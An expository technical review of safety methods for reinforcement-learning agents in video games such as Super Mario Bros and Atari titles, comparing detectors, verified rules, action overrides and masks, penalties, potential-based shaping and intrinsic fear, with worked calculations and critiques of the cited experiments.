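Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, looked for the bytes that store objects' positions in games for the Atari 2600, which has only 128 bytes of memory. They first wrote a detector for each game that finds objects on the screen by colour and expected location. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but only the paddle appears between the white lines. They then had people, trained agents or random programs play while the detector tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that changed along with the positions. They also altered single bytes to see what moved on the screen.

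Raw bytes from the game's memory often have to be converted before they can be used. In Kangaroo, the memory stores the player's height as a category, and in Riverraid the code has to add an offset to get the player's position. Delfosse and colleagues wrote code for 44 games that turns such values into a list of objects with their type, position and size. The colour-based detectors covered 46 games, but reading from memory was on average 50 times faster.

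On seven games, the memory method had an average F1 score of 94 percent when checked against the colour-based detectors. This score combines the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of objects found. SPOC, the better of two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels, scored 77 percent. The 94 percent therefore measures agreement between two hand-built methods rather than accuracy.

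Memory is sometimes the better source when it disagrees with the screen. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, so a ghost can be missing from a frame while its position is still in memory. The scoring counted reporting such a ghost as a mistake, and SPOC came out slightly ahead in that game. But a detector used for a safety rule should report invisible ghosts, because they can still kill the player.

A list of objects read from the game's memory may not include every danger. Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small things the agent can interact with and treat walls and mazes as background. A similar list for Mario would include turtles but might leave out pits, which are gaps in the background. The designer also has to decide which objects are dangerous, and when.

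### Detectors combined with proofs

A robot has no emulator memory to read, so some researchers have tried to make safety rules work reliably from images alone. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) used template matching in the Atari game Road Runner to locate the bird, the coyote and a car. A logical rule then determined which actions were safe. The agent still learned from the whole image, so it could learn to collect birdseed without a birdseed detector.

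A US patent on the method, *Formally safe symbolic reinforcement learning on visual inputs* (2022), gives an example of such a rule, in which the bird may not move right if the coyote is less than 31 pixels to its right and less than 6 pixels above or below it. The patent places the coyote 30 pixels to the right and 5 pixels away vertically, so the rule applies. Overestimating either distance by one pixel would stop it from applying. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure robust template matching.

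In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) replaced template matching with a small neural network and made the rule account for detection errors. Training the network required only one picture of each object and one of the background. They pasted the objects onto the background in random places to produce as many labelled examples as they wanted.

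In their simplest example, a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle. Let D be the measured distance, v the speed, T the longest time between decisions, B the strongest braking and e the allowance for detection error. The vehicle may choose an acceleration a only if

D > e + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B

The terms with T and T² outside the bracket give the distance covered before the next decision, and the last term is the braking distance after that. The reasoning is the same as in the Goomba example, except that the required distance now changes with speed. The researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that rules like this keep the agent safe.

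The researchers tested the method in four simple environments that they built or adapted from earlier research, none of them a commercial game. Ordinary PPO agents took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the environment. Agents with the detector and the verified rule took none in any of the four, and their final rewards were about the same or higher.

The proof holds only if the agent starts in a safe state and always has a safe action available, the equations of motion are right, and the detector locates every relevant object to within a known error. Hunt and colleagues assume the last condition rather than prove it. The condition allows the detector to place a Goomba a few pixels from its true position, but not to miss a turtle entirely.

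## Overriding or masking the agent's actions

When a detector reports a threat, the most direct response is to stop the agent from taking a fatal action. An override lets the agent choose an action, then executes a fixed one instead. An action mask removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The two methods differ in what the agent learns when Mario jumps over a Goomba, even though the jump might look the same on screen.

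### The two algorithms

With an override, each step of actor-critic learning runs as follows:

1. The actor computes its probabilities π(a|s) and draws a proposed action a.
2. The detector measures the distance to the nearest threat.
3. If the distance is below the trigger distance, the program executes a fixed action e, such as "jump". Otherwise it executes the proposal, so e = a.
4. The game returns a reward and a new state, and the program computes the temporal-difference error δ as usual.
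5. The critic and the actor both learn from δ, the actor by a small step along δ∇ln π.

The designer must still choose which action to credit in step 5. The formula can use π(a|s), for the action the actor proposed, or π(e|s), for the action the game received. The override doesn't require access to the network, so a designer can add it to any agent.

A mask works inside the agent, on the actor's scores for the actions, which are called logits. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe the usual procedure:

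1. The network computes a logit for every action.
2. The program replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000.
3. Softmax gives the forbidden actions a probability of practically zero. The other actions keep their proportions to each other.
4. The agent draws an action from these masked probabilities, and the actor's update uses the same probabilities.

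Huang and Ontañón proved that this update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, which is all the policy gradient theorem requires. The agent therefore learns to play as well as it can with the actions the mask allows.

When a mask replaces a forbidden action's logit with a constant, that logit receives no gradient, because the constant doesn't depend on the network. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) calls such masks "gradient-free" for that reason. The name is slightly misleading, since the mask still changes the gradient for the permitted actions.

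### One jump, four different updates

Suppose a Goomba is close and the actor gives "right" a probability of 0.6, "jump" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1. The agent proposes "right", the rule replaces it with "jump", and the advantage is +2.

The gradient of ln π with respect to the logits has a simple form. It is 1 − π for the credited action and −π for every other action. Multiplying by the advantage gives the direction in which each logit moves:

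| Credited action | right | jump | wait | Probability of "right" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed ("right") | +0.80 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Executed ("jump") | −1.20 | +1.40 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
| Executed, with importance weighting | −0.36 | +0.42 | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| "Jump", under a mask that forbids "right" | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.59 |

The last column assumes a step size of 0.1. For the mask, it gives the probability that "right" would have if someone removed the mask.

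Suppose the agent proposes running, the constraint substitutes a jump, and the jump goes well. If the actor's formula credits the proposed action, the agent becomes more likely to choose running, which is dangerous, whereas crediting the executed action makes jumping more likely.

Importance weighting corrects the update when the actor didn't choose the executed action. It multiplies the update by the actor's probability of choosing that action, divided by the probability that the whole system, including the rule, executes it. Near a Goomba, the actor jumps with probability 0.3, but the rule always makes the agent jump, so the weight is 0.3 / 1 = 0.3. If the rule replaced only "right", which the actor chooses with probability 0.6, the system would jump with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the weight would be 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3.

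Under the mask, the agent can't propose "right". The other two probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the example assumes that the agent drew "jump" and got the same advantage. The update changes only the logits for jumping and waiting. Those changes lower the unmasked probability of "right" slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59, even though its own logit stays the same.

### Why the actor learns nothing near a threat

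A single update can point the wrong way by chance, so the average matters more. Suppose the override always jumps near a threat and the program credits the proposal. The outcome then has nothing to do with what the actor proposed, and the advantage A has the same average for every proposal. It can therefore come out of the sum over actions:

E[A∇ln π(a|s)] = E[A] × Σ π(a|s)∇ln π(a|s) = E[A] × ∇Σ π(a|s) = 0

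The second step uses π∇ln π = ∇π. The last step follows because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. In the example, the logit for "right" moves by an average of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0 over the three possible proposals.

So, on average, the actor learns nothing in the states where the rule acts. Spieker (2021) makes a similar point without the mathematics in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*: an agent doesn't learn that an outside mechanism has overruled it, so it doesn't learn to avoid the action next time.

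Individual updates still change the logits randomly. The network also shares weights between states, so rewards for running right on open ground make the actor more likely to choose to run right in similar frames that contain a Goomba. Nothing in the actor's experience near the Goomba counteracts this.

Meanwhile, the critic learns to value states near Goombas as if Goombas were harmless. In the example from the first section, jumping earned a reward of 8 and led to a state worth 20, with γ at 0.9. With the override on, the value of the state near the Goomba settles at 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26. Suppose that without the override, either running or waiting would kill Mario and give a reward of −15. The state's value under the actor's own probabilities would then be 0.3 × 26 − 0.7 × 15 = −2.7.

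The critic's value of 26 is correct as long as the rule works. But the actor uses the critic's values to judge its earlier actions, so it doesn't learn to keep its distance from Goombas. If the detector then misses one, the actor is in control without having been trained for the situation. The resulting death produces an error of −15 − 26 = −41, which the actor can learn from. With a fixed override, the actor gets this kind of error only when the detector fails.

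Other versions of the rule avoid only part of this problem. If the override replaces "right" with "jump" but lets "wait" through, the proposal affects the outcome, so the actor can learn that waiting is worse than jumping. It still can't learn how running compares with jumping, because both proposals result in the same jump.

Crediting the executed action helps at first, because the actor shifts towards jumping as long as jumps turn out better than the critic expects. But the critic learns from the same jumps, and once it values the state at 26, the average advantage of jumping there is zero. The actor then stops learning, whatever probability of jumping it has reached. Importance weighting doesn't help, since it only rescales an update that averages zero and provides no information about actions that the rule never executes.

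A mask has the same limitation if it permits only one action, such as "jump", because that action then has a probability of 1 and a gradient of zero. If the mask permits two or more actions, the agent can learn which of them is best. This is the main advantage of a mask over a fixed override.

A designer who wants the actor to copy the rule could treat the rule's action as a demonstration. The program would then raise the probability of "jump" near a Goomba regardless of the advantage.

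### What happens when the mask comes off

Huang and Ontañón tested masks in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game made for research. A PPO agent had to send a worker to harvest resources, and earned 1 point for each harvest and each delivery. At every step it had to select a unit on the map. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so on the largest map a randomly chosen square was valid 0.34 percent of the time.

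They compared the mask with a penalty for invalid choices, trying penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They also took agents that had trained with a mask and tested them without it. The table gives the average return over four runs:

| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
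| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Agents penalised for invalid choices kept up with masked agents only on the smallest map. On the 10 × 10 map, penalised agents took 1.6 to 3.4 percent of training to find their first reward, while masked agents took about 0.05 percent. The largest penalty, a full point for each invalid choice, did the most harm. Even on the smallest map, agents trained with it stopped making invalid choices but earned no reward.

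These results are more relevant to finding rare valid actions than to avoiding deaths. Mario has few actions, and most of them are valid most of the time, so a penalty wouldn't fail there for the same reason.

The last column is more relevant to safety. Huang and Ontañón conclude that the agents still behaved usefully without the mask, and the agents' returns were far better than those of most penalised agents. But they selected an invalid unit between 64 and 165 times on average in episodes of at most 200 steps. Such a mistake wastes a turn in µRTS, whereas a single mistake could end the game if the mask were keeping Mario out of pits.

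Huang and Ontañón also tried a method they call naive masking, in which the agent samples actions from the masked probabilities but the update uses the unmasked ones. This in effect credits the executed action, as in the second row of the earlier table. Naive masking also reached high returns, but the policy changed much more between updates. On the largest map, the agents needed 49 percent of training to solve the task, compared with 18 percent under a proper mask.

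Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a sharper drop in performance than earlier work had when the mask was removed. They tested agents in Craftax and MiniHack, two games of exploration and survival with many possible actions, and the performance of agents trained with an ordinary mask collapsed without it. They count an action as invalid if it can't work or would be catastrophic, such as walking into lava, so their analysis also covers safety rules.

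They traced the collapse to the network's last shared layer, which represents the state before the network scores the actions. This layer represented states in which an action was valid much like states in which it wasn't, with a correlation near 0.8. The mask had excluded invalid actions throughout training, so the network didn't have to learn the difference.

### "Jump right" in Super Mario Bros

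Abdul Aziz tested a fixed override on an actor-critic agent in Mario. When a detector placed a Goomba within a set distance, the program executed "jump right" regardless of what the agent had chosen. The agent could choose actions including running right, jumping, jumping right and doing nothing.

Each agent trained for 20,000 episodes, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Abdul Aziz compared two network designs. One used separate networks for the actor and the critic, and the other used a shared network with two outputs. The agents received either four or eight stacked frames. The main measure was the running total of deaths:

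| Rule | Networks | Frames | Deaths over 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | separate | 4 | kept rising in a straight line |
| jump right | separate | 4 | rose sharply, then levelled off near episode 10,000 |
| jump right | separate | 8 | kept rising, more slowly than without the rule |
| jump right | shared | 4 | levelled off after about episode 12,500 |

The shared network took longer to level off but had accumulated fewer deaths by then. The thesis's discussion puts the plateau of the best configuration near episode 1,000, but its abstract and results give 10,000. Episode length supports the later figure, because it rose sharply only after about episode 8,000.

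Abdul Aziz concludes that the rule made the agent much safer but lowered its performance. The average reward started high, then fell to a stable minimum at around episode 10,000. Abdul Aziz attributes the fall to the rule, which may have limited the agent's exploration.

A less flattering explanation for the drop in deaths is that Mario was standing still or running against a pipe until the clock ran out. An episode ends when Mario dies, reaches the flag or runs out of time. If deaths nearly stopped after episode 10,000, later episodes must have ended at the flag or on the clock. Reaching the flag would have brought a high reward, but the reward was at its lowest, so most of these episodes probably ran out of time. Knowing how far Mario got would settle the question, but Abdul Aziz doesn't report it.

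The agent with the rule also had a lower and steadier loss. This doesn't necessarily mean that it learned better, though Abdul Aziz interprets it that way. The actor's loss is −ln π(a|s) multiplied by the advantage, so it approaches zero whenever the policy almost always selects the same action, whether that action is good or bad.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The agent without the rule had learned to die early to escape the time penalty, so it was easy to outperform. The thesis shows one curve per configuration and reports no repeated runs, so differences between the shared and separate networks, or between four and eight frames, could be due to chance.

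The printed pseudocode also has the credit problem described above. It draws an action from the policy, executes the predefined action instead if danger is near, and then updates the policy with the action it drew. If the code matched the pseudocode, the actor learned nothing on average from the Goombas the detector caught, and any learning about Goombas would have come from the ones it missed. The thesis doesn't test the agent with the rule switched off, which would show how much it had learned.

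An override that always sends "jump right" can also fail because of how the game handles the jump button. Mario jumps only when the button is newly pressed, so holding it down after he lands doesn't start another jump. If the agent itself has just chosen "jump right", the button may still be down when Mario lands near a Goomba. The override then sends the same command, which keeps the button down, and Mario runs into the Goomba instead of jumping.

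The program can avoid this by releasing the button before pressing it. With a four-frame skip, the release takes four frames, which would add 12 pixels to the trigger distance at the previous section's invented closing speed of 3 pixels per frame. A recorded sequence of button presses like Folkers's can include the release.

### Rule layers in other games

Several other experiments put rules between a learning agent and a game. Two of them used DQN, which has no actor, so crediting the executed action is easier. DQN stores what happened in a memory and can learn the value of a jump from any jump, whether the agent or the rules chose it. But it gets no data on the forbidden action, so its estimate of that action's value near a threat depends on what the network has learned from other situations.

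Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote rules that each name a condition and a set of acceptable actions. If the agent's choice isn't in the set, the program replaces it with a random action from the set, with probability

P = p₀ × gᵗ

where t is time and g is a decay rate. For safety rules, both p₀ and g are 1, so the rule always applies. For what Zhang and colleagues call acceleration rules, g was 0.8, and the rule gradually gave way to the agent.

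The acceleration rules were simple strategies. In Breakout, the paddle moved towards the ball. In Flappy Bird, the bird flapped when it came too close to the lower pipe and stopped flapping near the upper one. In Space War, a shooting game, the plane moved towards the nearest enemy, even though a collision ends the episode.

| Game | Training time saved for the same reward | Extra reward for the same training time |
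|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Space War | 7.9% | 81.8% |
| Breakout | 32.0% | 107.6% |

It's unclear how long the rules stayed active. Zhang and colleagues describe the decay as if it ran over all of training, but in the printed algorithm, t counts the steps within an episode. Since 0.8 to the power of 20 is about 0.01, the rules would then have almost vanished after the first 20 steps of each episode and returned in the next.

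The safety rule was tested only in a small grid world with traps. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 1 for each move, and lost 600 for falling into a trap. The rule forbade any move into a neighbouring trap. This covered every way of falling in, so it guaranteed that the agent never fell into one. The agent also performed much better early in training, which is the more useful finding.

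Rules that cover every situation are harder to write for commercial games. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, wrote rules about the objects next to the agent, such as "don't move up if a car is close and directly above". They tested the rules in four Atari games and in Crossroad, a simpler road-crossing game of their own. If an action broke a rule, the program replaced it with a random safe one, or with any random action if none was safe.

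DQN explores by sometimes choosing an action at random. In one version, Nikonova and colleagues checked only these random choices, and in the other they checked every action. The table gives the highest reward each agent reached in 25,000 episodes of training:

| Game | No rules | Rules for random actions | Rules for all actions | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
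| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 | 4,335 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 | 6,952 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 | 1,669 |

The rules improved the score in every game, whereas reward fell in Abdul Aziz's experiment. Nikonova and colleagues had deliberately chosen games in which playing well requires staying safe. Their replacement actions also varied, so the agent saw more than one way out of each danger. But a maximum score over 25,000 episodes depends partly on luck. These are also training scores, and the rules were still active in the version that checked all actions.

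Deaths and collisions fell in all five games but never to zero. Nikonova and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the rules covering only a single step. In Ms. Pac-Man, a series of individually safe moves can still lead the agent into a corner where the ghosts close in.

They also compared the rules with a penalty in Crossroad, where one agent lost a point for each collision. That agent did no better than ordinary DQN, and both did worse than the agents with rules.

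Spieker compared overrides and masks directly, using PPO and ten runs for each method. In the first test, a single-player card game, the agent placed 98 cards on four piles in rising or falling order. Many of the 32 possible moves were illegal at any given time. Spieker tried three kinds of help:

- An override replaced an illegal move with the legal one that changed a pile's top card the least, which is a sensible strategy in itself.
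- A mask removed the illegal moves before the agent chose.
- A filter on the input hid cards that didn't fit on any pile.

All three beat plain PPO. The mask did best from the start and reached its final level sooner than the override, even though the override replaced some of the agent's actions with good ones. This fits the credit problem, since Spieker notes that under an override the reward doesn't match the action the agent selected.

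The ranking changed in the second test, a maze of four rooms in which the agent had to collect 16 different items and avoid duplicates. The input filter did best by making duplicates look like walls. The mask acted only when the agent stood directly in front of an item, so it could stop the agent from collecting a duplicate but not from wasting steps crossing a room to reach it.

### Penalising a blocked action or staying silent

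When a rule blocks an action, the program can also penalize the agent for proposing it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this without access to the agent's network. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the program doesn't pass it to the game. Instead, it sends the agent a large negative reward and the same state, and the agent chooses again until it proposes an acceptable action.

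To the agent, the action appears to have brought a large penalty and left the state unchanged. With the critic's value of 26 from above and a penalty of 15, the error is −15 + 0.9 × 26 − 26 = −17.6. The actor becomes less likely to propose the action, and the critic's value for the state falls. Under a silent override, the critic would have continued to value that state as if it were harmless.

Abel and colleagues tried this in Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong. They added a speed limit for the paddle and treated exceeding it as the catastrophe. A program checked every action in place of the human overseer. They ran 16 trials, training the agent with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO.

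The blocked agent never broke the limit and performed much better early on than the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent slowly learned to respect the limit, and after 400,000 actions it performed nearly as well, but its total return over the whole of training was about five times worse. The transitions in which an action led back to the same state didn't visibly harm learning. The performance curves don't show how often the blocked agent still tried to speed at the end of training.

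Someone must decide which actions to block. Abel and colleagues prove a result for a designer who knows roughly how good each action is. They assume that every estimate Q_H(s,a) is within β of the true value of taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterward. The program then blocks each action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state.

The program never blocks the best action. That action's estimate can be at most β too low, and a rival's at most β too high, so the best action's estimate can't be more than 2β below the rival's. An action the program allows can be at most 4β worse than the best. If β is 5 and the estimates are 26 for "jump", 18 for "right" and 2 for "wait", the program blocks only "wait", the one action more than 10 below the highest estimate. Moving right might still be fatal, so the errors in the designer's estimates have to be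 small relative to the harm of a catastrophe. The proof also covers only a single choice. An agent that lost 4β at every step could fall behind by as much as 4β/(1 − γ), which is 40β at γ = 0.9.

A penalty fixes the zero gradient because it depends on the action the actor proposed. If the rule always makes the agent jump but subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the actor proposed "right", the average update becomes −2 × 0.6 × (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) = (−0.48, +0.36, +0.12). The probability of "right" falls, and it keeps falling after the critic's estimates have become accurate.

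A penalty that is too large can stop an agent from trying anything, as the µRTS agents showed. Zabounidis and colleagues also found that when an agent learns that an action is bad in the states it has visited, the shared weights make the action less likely in states it hasn't reached yet. Their example is "descend", which is useless everywhere except on a staircase. By the time the agent finds a staircase, it may have almost no chance of trying the action.

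For networks with a simplified structure, they prove that when the action first becomes useful, its probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression from all training steps so far. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability has dropped from 0.1 to less than 0.001. An entropy bonus limits the drop but makes learning less efficient. A mask avoids the suppression because forbidden actions receive no gradient.

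*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) also argues against punishing the proposal. One policy proposes an action to earn reward, and a second policy adds a correction to make it safe. The actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, so the executed action usually depends on the proposal, and the first policy can learn how its proposals affect the result. In some obstacle-filled simulations, the pair performed well and broke a safety constraint only once in 2,000 steps. However, the second policy learns from violations, so unlike a hand-written rule, it can't prevent the first violation.

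If the rule will stay in place and the detector is reliable, the designer loses little by giving the agent no signal about what the rule blocks, and masking is the better way to do this. If the agent will later have to play without the rule, it needs such a signal. Zabounidis and colleagues provide one without changing the reward, by training with a mask and having the network also learn to predict which actions the mask allows. At test time, the agent uses its own predictions as the mask. In their main comparison, it scored 43.2 this way and 43.9 with the true mask.

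## Penalties, danger signals and cost limits

A designer can also leave every action available and change what the agent learns from, by adding a penalty to the reward, a danger signal to the input, or a separate count of costs with a limit. These signals can't prevent the first death, but they are meant to produce a trained agent that avoids danger without a rule to stop it. An agent trained with a badly chosen signal can instead learn to die at once or to stand still.

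### When dying costs less than waiting

The simplest signal is a penalty for dying. Kauten's software subtracts 15 from the reward when Mario dies and 1 each time the game clock ticks. Abdul Aziz reports that the actor-critic agent without an override learned to get itself killed by an enemy straight away, because death ended the clock penalties.

A short calculation shows when this pays. If standing still costs c per decision, standing still forever costs

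c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Abdul Aziz used γ = 0.99, which makes the total penalty for waiting 100c. Death carries a single penalty of 15, which is smaller than the total for waiting if c is above 0.15.

The game clock starts at 400 and loses one unit every 24 frames. An agent that decides every four frames makes six decisions per clock unit, so c averages 1/6, or about 0.167. Waiting then carries a total discounted penalty of 16.7, slightly more than the penalty for dying. The clock runs out after 2,400 decisions, by which point discounting has made any further penalty negligible.

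Small changes in the settings reverse the result:

| Discount factor | Frames per decision | Cost of waiting | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 16.7 | dying |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.2 | waiting |
| 0.98 | 4 | 8.3 | waiting |
| 0.995 | 4 | 33.3 | dying |

The amount of frame skipping can therefore decide whether suicide is worthwhile.

There are two reasons to doubt that the agent was dying on purpose to avoid the time penalty. First, running right earns far more reward than the time penalty removes, so dying early only helps an agent that can't get past the enemy. An agent that had learned only to hold "right" would also die at the first Goomba, and its episodes would be just as short. Second, Abdul Aziz names a version of the game that gives Mario three lives. Unless the code ended the episode at the first death, the agent had to take the death penalty three times to stop the time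 penalty, and it would lose more reward that way than by waiting. Abdul Aziz doesn't say how the code handled this.

Abdul Aziz responded by adding an extra penalty for deaths caused by enemies or pits, but doesn't give its size. On the figures above, any amount over 1.7 would make a single death lose the agent more reward than waiting. The designer would have to add it outside Kauten's software, because the software clips rewards at −15. The thesis still describes the agent shown in its graphs as dying on purpose, so either that agent trained without the extra penalty or the penalty didn't work.

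A penalty that is too large causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent early in training survives one Goomba in five, and getting past is worth 30. With a death penalty of 15, an attempt is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 15 = −6, which is better than the −16.7 for waiting. With a penalty of 50, an attempt is worth −34, so the agent does better by waiting. It gets no more practice at jumping, so its chance of survival never improves.

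MO-Gymnasium's variant of the game makes these trade-offs easier to see by reporting progress, lost time and death as separate numbers, with −25 for a death. The designer chooses how to weigh them.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy the same

Reward shaping means adding rewards or penalties of the designer's own to those of the game. Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of it in 1999 that can't change which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the program adds

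F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel except at the two ends:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here T is the length of the episode. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

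Suppose Φ is −10 close to a Goomba and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. When Mario comes close, the agent receives a penalty of 9, since 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. When he moves away on the next step, it receives a reward of 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The penalty and the discounted reward add up to zero, but the penalty still warns the agent as soon as Mario comes close.

A plain penalty of 10 for coming close to a Goomba is not reversed when the agent moves away. If running past the Goomba would otherwise earn 5 more reward than stopping in front of it, the penalty makes stopping the better choice. A plain bonus for moving away is no better, because an agent that can walk left could collect it repeatedly by stepping towards the Goomba and back.

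The agent also recovers the entry penalty when Mario dies in the danger zone. The potential becomes zero at the end of the episode, so the program adds 10 to the agent's reward at the moment of death. This only cancels the penalty for entering the zone, and a designer who removes it as an apparent bug is in effect increasing the death penalty.

For an actor-critic agent, the effect is easy to trace. Shaping lowers the true value of every state by Φ(s), so an accurate critic learns V(s) − Φ(s). Putting this into the temporal-difference error gives

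r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Once the critic is accurate, the agent's error is the same as it would have been without shaping, so shaping no longer affects the actor. Shaping helps early in training, when it has the same effect as starting the critic with values 10 points lower for states near Goombas.

Potential-based shaping can help an agent discover danger sooner, but it can't make the agent more careful than the game's own reward requires. If dying at once was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterward. A designer who wants more caution has to change the goal.

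In *System III*, Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023) wrote safety rules as logical formulas, such as one requiring a minimum distance from every hazard. A network predicted the next state, and the agent, trained with A3C, received a reward of 1 if the prediction satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. They tested the method on simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks, so the results may not carry over to video games.

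Barez and colleagues' agent achieved an average return of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and satisfied the constraints 95 percent of the time. Ordinary PPO had a return of 1.0 but satisfied them only 16 percent of the time. Barez and colleagues also report a return of 0.15 for a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty, but their breakdown by robot gives it returns between 0.21 and 0.88, all above 0.15, so that comparison is unreliable.

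A bonus for every safe step rewards the agent for staying where it is if the formula for safety includes only hazards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per decision adds up to a discounted total of 100, so Mario could earn about 83 by standing in a safe place forever, even after the clock penalty is subtracted. Barez and colleagues' formula for the robots also required closeness to the goal, and it replaced the environment's own reward entirely.

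### Giving the agent the distance to a Goomba

Milenov kept the reward unchanged and gave the agent the detector's measurement of the distance to the nearest Goomba as an extra input, without adding any rule for how to use it. The input went into a layer shared by the actor and the critic.

Milenov trained three agents for 10,000 episodes each. The first was a plain one-step actor-critic agent. The second had three critics instead of one and used the average of their estimates. Its training loss also included the variance between the three estimates, which pushed them closer together. The third had the three critics and the distance signal. All three agents could choose among seven actions, including walking left and doing nothing.

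| Agent | Deaths in 10,000 episodes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | more than 500 | high at times, with sharp drops |
| Three critics | 70 | steadier, occasionally negative |
| Three critics and distance | 13 | collapsed shortly before episode 2,000 and stayed low |

Milenov attributes the second agent's improvement to better value estimates, which helped it choose better actions. Milenov offers two explanations for the third agent's collapse. The first is that the agent couldn't tell what the number meant. The number changed as Mario and a Goomba moved, but nothing on the screen corresponded to the huge placeholder for "no Goomba". The second is that the agent learned to avoid the first Goomba and then got stuck somewhere, episode after episode.

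The second explanation fits the death counts well. Milenov ended an episode when the score hadn't risen for 100 moves, and didn't count this as a death. The third agent died only 13 times, so at least 9,987 of its episodes ended some other way. Given the low scores, most of those probably ended because Mario had stopped making progress. Even the plain agent died in only about one episode in 20, if its total deaths were not far above 500.

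The placeholder may also have caused the agent to get stuck. A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so an input thousands of times larger than the others can outweigh them. The agent would then behave almost identically on every screen without a Goomba, whatever obstacle was in front of it. The thesis doesn't give the size of the placeholder, so this is a guess. A safer design would scale the distance to between 0 and 1 and add a second input that records whether the detector found a Goomba.

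The thesis reports one run of each agent, so some of the difference between 70 and 13 deaths could be luck. The larger drop, from over 500 to 70, came from an agent with no danger signal, so deaths can evidently fall for reasons unrelated to recognising enemies. Milenov says the signal had some effect, but that it's unclear whether the effect was good or bad.

### Why agents forget what killed them

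An agent learns from a penalty only while deaths keep appearing in its training data. Once it learns to avoid a danger, it stops producing examples of that danger. The network keeps training on other experience, and because all states share its weights, its estimates for the dangerous states drift. It may eventually rate the fatal action highly again. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and a larger penalty doesn't prevent it, because the agent can forget a large penalty too.

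*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a tiny game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right each turn by 0.01, plus some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it increases as the player climbs to the right. If the player goes beyond 1, they fall off and the episode ends.

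Lipton and colleagues trained a DQN agent in a game that rewards the player for going higher but has an edge the player can fall off. A sensible player walks up to a point near the edge and turns back whenever it gets too close. The agent learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it began moving right in every state. The falls had dropped out of its memory of past experience, so nothing counteracted the reward for going higher. Sampling catastrophes such as these falls more often did not improve on ordinary DQN.

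Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise approaching danger:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the k states before it in a danger memory. It stores the earlier states of the episode in a safe memory.
2. The second network, called the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from both. Its output F(s) estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within k steps.
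3. The program subtracts this estimate, multiplied by a fear factor λ, from the value that DQN is learning to predict.

The learning target becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where the maximum is taken over the next actions a′. (Lipton and colleagues leave out γ in their printed version.) If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. Catastrophes are rare, so the danger memory can keep all of them, and the fear model goes on training on them long after the agent has stopped dying.

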